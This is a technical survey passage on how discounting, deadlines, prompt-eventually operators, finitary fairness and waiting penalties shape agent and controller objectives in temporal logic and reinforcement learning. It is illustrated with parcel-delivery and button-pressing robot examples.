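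The drawback of discounting is clearest when a fast route is also risky. For example, a robot has to deliver a parcel by one of two routes. The slow route always succeeds, at step 30. The fast route succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails for good. The slow route scores 1 and the fast one 0.6 under plain "eventually", but they score $\lambda^{30}$ and $0.6\,\lambda$ under $F_\lambda\,\textit{delivered}$.

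| $\lambda$ | Slow route | Fast route | Better route | Highest risk of failure worth taking to save 29 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.57 | Fast | 77% |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.59 | Fast | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.59 | Slow | 25% |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.60 | Slow | 3% |

The order flips where $\lambda^{29} = 0.6$, at $\lambda \approx 0.983$. This threshold depends on the routes: if the slow one took 300 steps, the threshold would be about 0.998, and a robot with a factor of 0.99 would switch to the fast route. With a factor very close to 1, the robot uses speed only to break ties, but with any fixed factor below 1, it gives up some chance of success if the safe route is long enough.

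The last column doesn't depend on when the choice arises, because exponential discounting reduces value by the same proportion at every step. Almagor and colleagues also allow other functions, such as $1/(i+1)$ for a success at step $i$. Under this function, the fast route scores 0.30 and the slow one 0.03 if the robot sets out now. If both routes start 1,000 steps later, the slow route scores higher, with 0.00097 against 0.00060. A robot that plans the later trip today would choose the slow route, but it would switch to the fast one if it re-evaluated the goal on departure.

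### Does the factor measure anything?

Whether a discount factor of 0.95 gives the right answer depends on why delay is bad. Suppose the parcel is medicine and the patient has a 5% chance of dying at each step. Then 0.57 and 0.21 are the actual chances that the medicine arrives in time by the fast and certain routes, and a robot that takes the certain route makes a serious mistake. If nothing gets worse while the parcel is on its way, taking the fast route lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points with no benefit.

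Defenders of discounting think that many goals lose value when they are delayed. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train agents to follow LTL instructions that they haven't seen before. They prove that the guarantee of eventual discounting, which ignores the steps between visits to accepting states, carries over to many instructions at once. They nevertheless discount every step, because in practice people often prefer a faster policy even if it succeeds slightly less often. Valuing speed also gives an agent a reason to plan ahead. If it is told to visit a blue zone and then a green one, it should pick a blue zone near a green one rather than just the closest blue zone.

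For a single "eventually", Jackermeier and Abate's objective ranks policies exactly as discounted LTL does. For recurring goals, it also rewards frequent visits, which can lower the chance of success. Their appendix illustrates this with the earlier choice from Voloshin and colleagues between a loop that is certain to succeed and a risky one that accepts twice as often. If the risk of failure is 0.01, any discount factor above about 0.01 favours the risky loop. Losing one percentage point of success to accept twice as often seems a fair trade, but the objective also favours the risky loop at a 40% risk of failure when the factor is above 2/3, so "slightly" is accurate only in some environments. In their experiments, Jackermeier and Abate beat earlier methods on both success and speed. They left testing their method with eventual discounting to future work, so the results don't show how much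 success was lost to the discounting itself.

Critics answer that the discount factor is seldom based on a known figure for how much value is lost by waiting. Voloshin and colleagues call the resulting choices "catastrophic myopic behavior". According to *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the factor serves to keep infinite sums finite, and almost all studies set it close to 1, for instance to 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call such a factor artificial and consider it a problem wherever the environment has no discounting of its own. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) adds that the factor must exceed a critical value if the agent is meant to do well over the long run, and that this value varies by task and can't be determined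 in advance. Even 0.99 can be too low. In tests reported in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), agents with this factor earned far less than the optimum, while agents that maximised average reward did well.

Most of these critics are writing about tasks that go on forever, and several recommend average reward instead of discounting. Average reward would work poorly for the parcel robot, because a long-run average ignores how late the parcel arrives. But their complaint about how people choose the discount factor still applies to the robot.

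A designer can choose the factor $\lambda$ by deciding how much of the chance of success to give up to finish sooner. Someone who would give up 1% of it to save 100 steps needs $\lambda^{100} = 0.99$, or a $\lambda$ of about 0.9999. Using the usual 0.99 means giving up 63% for the same saving. But the higher factor makes learning harder, since the horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 grows from 459 steps to about 46,000. Designers therefore have a practical reason to pick a lower factor than the one that matches the trade-off they want.

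## Deadlines and unknown but fixed bounds

A discount factor makes every step of delay cost something, but designers seldom have a good reason for the factor they choose. A deadline is easier to choose, because people usually know roughly how long they are willing to wait. Let $F_{\leq k}\,p$ mean that $p$ holds within $k$ steps. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, note that when time passes in whole steps this is ordinary LTL, an abbreviation for nested "next" operators:

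$$F_{\leq k}\,p \;=\; p \lor X(p \lor X(p \lor \dots \lor X p)),$$

with $k$ copies of $X$. If $s_0$ is the state before the robot first acts, $F_{\leq 10}\,\textit{pressed}$ gives the robot ten chances to press.

### Watching a deadline

If the robot gets past step 10 without pressing, no continuation can satisfy $F_{\leq 10}\,\textit{pressed}$, so the goal is a safety property. Under formula progression, each wait lowers the bound, turning $F_{\leq 10}\,\textit{pressed}$ into $F_{\leq 9}\,\textit{pressed}$, then $F_{\leq 8}\,\textit{pressed}$ and so on, whereas $F\,\textit{pressed}$ stays unchanged. A monitor with a countdown can therefore report the violation as soon as it happens, which no monitor can do for the plain "eventually" goal.

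A monitor can check a standing rule such as $G(\textit{request} \to F_{\leq k}\,\textit{grant})$ with only one timer. It starts the timer when a request arrives and no other is pending, clears it at the next grant, and raises an alarm if the wait exceeds $k$ steps. Later requests don't need their own timers because the grant that satisfies the oldest request also satisfies them.

Unlike "eventually", a deadline counted in steps depends on whether the engineer models an arm movement as one transition or forty. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, uses units of time instead. It attaches an interval to each temporal operator, so $F_{[0,10]}\,\textit{pressed}$ can mean "within ten seconds" however finely the model divides the movement. MTL can also express minimum and exact delays. For example, $G(a \to F_{[1,1]}\,b)$ requires a $b$ exactly one time unit after every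 $a$.

Because MTL can express exact distances in time, no algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether some infinite sequence of events satisfies it when time stamps can be any real numbers. Such an algorithm does exist for metric interval temporal logic, a restricted version of MTL that forbids intervals consisting of a single point. This version can still express ordinary deadlines, because they need only an upper limit.

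### Planning with a countdown

An agent can plan for a deadline by treating the number of steps left as part of the state. Value iteration from 0 already does this, because its $j$th round computes $V_j(s)$, the best probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $j$ steps. After $k$ rounds, it gives the exact value for a deadline of $k$ steps. The countdown also removes the surplus solutions of the Bellman equation. Without a deadline, a non-target state that only loops back to itself has the equation $V = V$, which any number solves. The countdown changes this to $V_j = V_{j-1}$, and since $V_0 = 0$, $V_j$ is 0 for every $j$.

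The countdown multiplies the number of states. The robot that looked after a baby had a product with 940 states, and adding a 1,000-step deadline would raise this to about 941,000. Separate deadlines are worse, because each kind of request needs its own timer. With three kinds of request and 100-step deadlines, there are $101^3$, or about 1.03 million, combinations of timer values for every state of the world. A deadline of 1,000,000 steps takes seven digits to write in a formula, but the automaton has to count all million steps. A clock that ticks every ten steps would cut a single countdown to a tenth of its size, but the deadline could be off by up to ten steps.

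### Intervening before it is too late

An alarm at the deadline comes too late to help. A *shield* acts earlier by checking each action that a learning agent proposes and replacing it if it is too risky. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, built shields for regular safety properties, which include deadlines. A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise every history that has already violated it.

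Their method combines the automaton with the agent's world and labels a combined state unsafe if it records a violation. It then trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The backup policy learns by eventual discounting, which here gives a violation the same weight whenever it occurs. At step $t$, the shield accepts the task policy's action only if taking it and then following the backup policy would lead to a violation with probability below $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The thresholds $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, the total risk the designer accepts.

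Suppose the robot must press within ten steps, each press works with probability 0.9, and the designer accepts a 5% risk, divided equally into ten thresholds of 0.005. The task policy always proposes packing boxes instead of pressing. With three chances left, the backup policy fails with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, and with two it fails with probability 0.01. The shield therefore allows seven steps of packing and forces a press at step 8. This enforces the deadline without making the robot press earlier than the accepted risk requires.

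Goodall and Belardinelli prove guarantees for three cases: the agent knows the transition probabilities, estimates them from data, or learns the risk directly without a model. In small worlds, their experiments agreed with the theory, and comparable methods did not reliably both satisfy the constraint and earn a good return. They also extended the method to neural networks, where it reduced violations. With neural networks, the guarantee depends on how well calibrated the learned model is, so a shield may still intervene too late.

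### What a deadline leaves open

With ten steps left before the deadline, the robot with the reliable button still has a tie, because pressing and waiting both have value 1 until only one step is left. A value-maximising robot may therefore wait nine times and press on the last step, and it will do so if it earns a reward for packing.

If the button is unreliable, the robot is no longer indifferent between pressing now and pressing later. Suppose each press works with probability 1/2 and a failed press does no harm. A robot with $j$ chances left succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-j}$ if it presses every time, but with probability at most $1 - 2^{-(j-1)}$ if it waits once, so it should press immediately. Under a plain "eventually" goal, both probabilities would be 1. A deadline therefore produces promptness only when the agent might need all its remaining chances.

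A deadline also gives no value to arriving even one step late. In the earlier choice between two delivery routes, the certain route arrives at step 30. With a deadline of 10 steps, that route has a value of 0, so the robot takes the route that fails 40% of the time. It makes the same choice with a deadline of 29 steps, but switches to the certain route with a deadline of 30. Ignoring late arrivals is right if the parcel is worthless after the deadline, but not if someone chose 10 only because it is a round number.

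Once the robot has missed the deadline, the goal is false whatever it does next, so it has no reason to press. A designer who still wants a late press must include that in the objective. For example, the robot could first maximise the probability of pressing within ten steps and then, among the policies that achieve this maximum, choose one that maximises the probability of pressing at all.

### Bounds without a number

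A designer may want a time limit without being able to specify it. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) points out that when an algorithm constructs a system, the achievable response time is usually unknown. According to Kupferman and colleagues, designers tend to write "eventually" as shorthand for "within $k$ steps" with $k$ unknown or too large to write out.

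For simple goals such as $F\,p$, "eventually" can safely be read as "within some fixed number of steps". If every run of a system with $n$ states eventually reaches $p$, then every run reaches it within $n$ steps, because a longer wait would pass through some state twice, and the system could repeat that loop forever without reaching $p$. This reading fails for $FG\,p$. Suppose a lamp starts lit, may go out once for a single step at any time, and otherwise stays lit. Every run satisfies $FG\,\textit{lit}$, but for any $k$ the lamp may go out after step $k$, so no bound covers all runs.

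Kupferman and colleagues therefore added an operator $F_p$, "prompt eventually", to LTL and called the result PROMPT-LTL. A system satisfies a PROMPT-LTL formula if there is a single $k$ for which all its runs satisfy the formula with every $F_p$ replaced by $F_{\leq k}$. The lamp satisfies $FG\,\textit{lit}$ but not $F_p G\,\textit{lit}$, because no single $k$ works for all its runs.

Searching for $k$ directly would be slow, because it can be very large. Kupferman and colleagues avoid the search by colouring each step of a run green or red, which divides the run into blocks of one colour. They replace each $F_p\,\psi$ by an LTL formula that requires $\psi$ to arrive within two blocks:

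$$(g \to (g\,U\,(\neg g\,U\,\psi))) \land (\neg g \to (\neg g\,U\,(g\,U\,\psi))),$$

where $g$ means "green". If no block is longer than $k$ steps, every prompt eventuality comes true within $2k$ steps. LTL can't say that the blocks have a common maximum length, but it can say that the colours alternate forever, $GF\,g \land GF\,\neg g$, and finiteness supplies the rest.

An algorithm that constructs a controller can have the controller set the colours too. Suppose the controller has $n$ states. If a block lasted more than $n+1$ steps, the controller would visit some state twice within it, and repeating the inputs between those visits could keep it in that loop forever. The colour would then never change again, which would violate the formula. So a controller with 50 states fulfils every prompt promise within 102 steps, even though no one specified that bound.

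To check an existing system, the algorithm instead looks for a coloured run that violates the new formula and visits some state twice in every block. Repeating the loops between these visits makes the blocks arbitrarily long, so this one run is enough to show that no bound $k$ works.

Promptness adds almost nothing to the computational complexity. Checking a system is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and PROMPT-LTL, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Kupferman and colleagues' algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the system. Constructing a controller is 2EXPTIME-complete in both logics, so the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

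However, the bound can be far too large to be useful. A formula of length proportional to $n$ can require an $n$-bit counter to count up to its maximum, which takes about $2^n$ steps. With $n = 30$, the counter takes more than a billion steps and still satisfies "prompt eventually".

One can find a good bound by putting variables into the formula. Kupferman and colleagues credit this idea to Rajeev Alur and others, whose parametric LTL includes operators such as $F_{\leq x}$ ("within $x$ steps") and $G_{\leq y}$ ("for at least the next $y$ steps"). One can then ask whether some values of the variables make the formula true, or which values are best. To keep these questions decidable, no variable may be both an upper and a lower bound.

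Horn, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Strategy Synthesis for Request-Response Games*, report that finding a controller for some values of the bounds is 2EXPTIME-complete, while the known method for the best values takes triply exponential time. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) reduces this to doubly exponential time by computing only an approximately optimal bound.

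### A separate bound for each run

Alur and Henzinger's finitary fairness lets the bound differ from run to run. A scheduler decides which of several processes moves next. Ordinary fairness only forbids the scheduler from ignoring a process forever. Finitary fairness requires every run to have some $k$ such that no available process waits for more than $k$ consecutive steps. The finitary version of a property is the union of all omega-regular safety properties contained in it. For $GF\,\textit{pressed}$, this union contains the runs in which the gaps between presses have an upper limit.

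The table applies four requirements to a robot that must press its button again and again.

| Robot | Always within 10 steps | Always promptly (PROMPT-LTL) | Finitary | Infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at every 8th step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presses at every 12th step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presses at every $N$th step, where an operator may pick any $N$ at the start | No | No | Yes | Yes |
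| Waits 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on between presses | No | No | No | Yes |

A monitor can detect a violation only when the bound is named, as in the first column, so leaving it unnamed gives up the main practical benefit of a deadline. If the robot has been idle for a million steps, the unnamed bound may be two million. For each particular $k$, "no gap longer than $k$" is a safety property, but Alur and Henzinger proved that the union over all $k$ isn't one, since any finite history extends to a run that satisfies it. The union isn't omega-regular either, so no LTL formula expresses it.

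The finitary version of $F\,\textit{pressed}$ is equivalent to $F\,\textit{pressed}$. In any run with a press, the first press happens at some step, and that step serves as the bound. Finitary requirements therefore add no constraint on an agent that puts off a one-time task.

Unknown but fixed bounds don't settle the packing robot's problem either. The robot can reach its best long-run average only if the waits between presses grow forever, which a finitary duty forbids. None of the remaining policies is best, because packing more boxes per press always raises the average. If the duty instead requires that a press always be at most ten steps away, the best policy packs ten boxes between presses and averages 0.91.

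A program with finitely many states satisfies the same temporal formulas under finitary fairness as under ordinary fairness. If it has a fair run that violates a temporal formula, it also has a violating fair run that repeats a loop forever, and the waits in a repeating loop have a maximum. Existing verification tools therefore work without modification.

The assumption is more useful for programs with infinitely many states. In Alur and Henzinger's example, a program increases a counter from 0 any number of times, then changes mode and counts back down to 0, where it stops. Ordinary fairness guarantees that the program stops, but doesn't limit the number of steps. If the scheduler postpones no available move more than $b$ times in a row, the counter can't exceed $b$, and the program stops within $2b^2 + 2b + 1$ steps, which is 221 for $b = 10$. The proof works for any $b$, so nobody needs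 to know its value.

A program can exploit a bound even when the bound's value is unknown. In the consensus problem, several processes have to agree on a value even though any of them may fail. Under ordinary fairness, no algorithm solves this, even for two processes. Finitary fairness makes it solvable by an algorithm that works in rounds and pauses for $r$ steps in round $r$ when it finds a conflict. Once $r$ exceeds the unknown bound, every working process must have taken a step during the pause, which is enough to resolve the conflict. The round number has no upper limit, and Alur and Henzinger proved that no algorithm with finite memory can solve consensus under finitary fairness.

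### Chance

Suppose each press works with probability 1/2 and the robot keeps trying. It eventually succeeds with probability 1. The probability that it succeeds within $k$ attempts is $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is about 0.999 for ten attempts and 0.999999 for twenty, but is less than 1 for every $k$. The robot does not satisfy $F_p\,\textit{pressed}$ because for every $k$ some run begins with $k+1$ failures.

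For a recurring duty, even requiring a separate bound for each run is too strict, because an endless series of attempts contains, with probability 1, streaks of failures of every length. Alur and Henzinger note the same about a scheduler that tosses a fair coin to choose between two processes, which is fair with probability 1 but satisfies finitary fairness with probability 0. Most people would still be happy with such a scheduler. In a million tosses, the chance that a given process ever waits 20 steps or more is about 38%, and for 30 steps about 0.05%.

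The remedy is to specify both a deadline and a probability, such as "within ten attempts with probability at least 0.999", which the robot narrowly meets. Leaving the deadline unspecified but keeping the probability doesn't make verification easier in general. Tible, Oualhadj and Varacca (2022), in *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas*, compared requiring a formula on all runs with requiring it on almost all runs. Both problems are PSPACE-complete for LTL, though earlier work had found that their complexities differ for the Muller fragment. The corresponding fragment with "prompt eventually" does not have the same algorithmic properties.

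### Waiting for a turn

An agent that shares a processor can always act within a fixed number of its own turns and still exceed any fixed bound measured in steps of the whole system. Suppose the robot's program presses the button on every third turn, but the scheduler leaves one step between the robot's turns at first, then two, then three, and so on. The scheduler is fair, but the gaps between presses grow without limit.

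In *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems*, Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann (2019) analyze how these bounds are affected by stuttering steps, during which a process stays in the same state while others move. LTL without the "next" operator can't distinguish two runs that differ only in stuttering. Adding "prompt eventually" changes this, because unlimited stuttering can exceed any bound. But if corresponding blocks of identical states differ in length by at most a factor of $d$, a formula that holds with bound $k$ on one run holds with bound $d \cdot k$ on the other.

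They therefore assume *bounded fairness*: for some $b$, every process moves at least once in any $b+1$ consecutive steps. For each $b$, the system must then have a bound $k$ that covers all runs. With $b = 9$, the robot gets a turn at least once every 10 steps, so it presses at least once every 30 steps. A model can enforce this assumption with one counter per process. Each counter resets when its process moves, and the run stops if any counter exceeds $b$.

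Alur and Henzinger had shown that ordinary hardware justifies such an assumption. If a system has $n$ kinds of moves, each taking between $\ell$ and $u$ units of time, then no continuously available move waits more than $k$ steps, for any whole number $k > n\,u/\ell$. With four kinds of moves, each taking between 1 and 5 milliseconds, $k = 21$ is enough.

However, bounded fairness as Jacobs and colleagues define it can assume more than a fair scheduler, because it counts the moves a process makes, not the turns the scheduler gives it. In their reader-writer example, a process can't read shared data while another process is writing. If a writer holds the data for too long, the reader can't move in time, and the assumption excludes the run. Part of the promptness therefore comes from assuming that writers finish soon.

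Under these conditions, Jacobs and colleagues proved that, for several kinds of systems, some prompt properties need checking only for a fixed number of processes, called the *cutoff*. If the property holds at the cutoff, it holds for any larger number of processes. The bound $k$ may still grow with the number of processes.

### Opponents that stall

Delays can also come from an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues studied finitary parity games, in which two players move a token around a graph whose vertices have numbered priorities. A visit to an odd priority counts as a request, and a later visit to a lower even priority answers it. One player must keep the wait for an answer within some fixed bound for every odd priority that recurs forever.

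In one of their examples, the opponent controls a state between the request and its answer and stays there one step longer in each round. The player wins the classical game, since either the answers keep coming or the opponent stalls forever and the requests stop. It can't win the finitary game, because it doesn't control how long the wait lasts. A lift controller does control the wait, and Chatterjee and colleagues use it to motivate the stricter condition, because nobody would accept a lift that always comes but takes longer every time.

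The algorithm repeatedly removes states from which the opponent can force a request that goes unanswered. From the remaining states, the player can answer every request within $n$ steps without memory, where $n$ is the number of states in the graph. Early failures don't count in the finitary game, so the algorithm then adds all states from which the player can reach this region and repeats the process on the rest. Its running time is at most proportional to $n^2 m$, where $m$ is the number of edges. The opponent may need unlimited memory because it must track how long to stall.

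With several kinds of requests, the order of service matters, as it did for the MetateM interpreter. Another example has two kinds of requests. Serving the newest first satisfies the classical condition but doesn't limit the wait, while serving the oldest first answers every request within six steps. The general algorithm for such games takes exponential time, and deciding who wins is NP-hard.

### Charging for the wait

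A fixed bound, whether known or unknown, doesn't reward an agent for being early. Horn and colleagues instead penalise every step of waiting. In their request-response games, the controller must answer every request, and each kind of request has a clock that shows how long the oldest open one has waited. At every step the controller incurs a penalty that increases strictly with each clock's reading, and it tries to minimise the long-run average penalty. In a small game with two kinds of requests, where the penalty equals the waiting time, a controller that alternates between the two kinds incurs a worst-case penalty of 56 every ten steps, an average of 5.6 per step.

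Because the penalty rises during the wait, one long wait adds up to a larger penalty than several short ones of the same total length. A wait of 100 steps has a total penalty of $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$, while ten waits of 10 steps total 550. Growing waits now show up in a long-run average. If the packing robot packs one box before the first press, two before the second and so on, its average penalty per step is about 32 after 97 rounds and rises without limit.

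Suppose the robot earns 1 per box and pays $c$ times the current waiting time at each step. If it packs $k$ boxes before each press, its average income is

$$\frac{k}{k+1} - \frac{c\,k}{2}.$$

With $c = 0.01$, the best choice is 13 boxes, so an optimal policy exists and has short waits. With $c = 0.0001$, the best choice is 140 boxes. With a constant penalty of $c$ per waiting step, there would be no best choice, because the income would be $(1-c)\,k/(k+1)$, which still rises with every extra box. Horn and colleagues use a similar example to show that an optimal finite-memory strategy may not exist when penalties are constant.

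With strictly increasing penalties, they proved that an optimal finite-memory strategy exists whenever the controller can win. The main step is to show that very long waits are unnecessary. If some request has already waited a long time and the game returns to an earlier position with every clock at least as high as before, the moves in between gained nothing, so the controller can skip them. Repeating this gives a strategy whose waits have a computable upper limit. The algorithm then includes the clocks in the state, up to that limit, and solves an ordinary mean-payoff game.

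The limit and the running time are both doubly exponential in the size of the game. Finding any winning strategy, without optimising the waits, takes only exponential time. Some games also force long waits on every strategy. In one family, each answer lets the opponent renew all requests of lower rank, and the controller loses if it answers a request while one of lower rank is open. The controller has to work through the requests like the digits of a binary counter. With 20 kinds of requests, an opponent that always renews them can delay the answer to the highest-ranked one until the controller's 524,288th visit to the central state.
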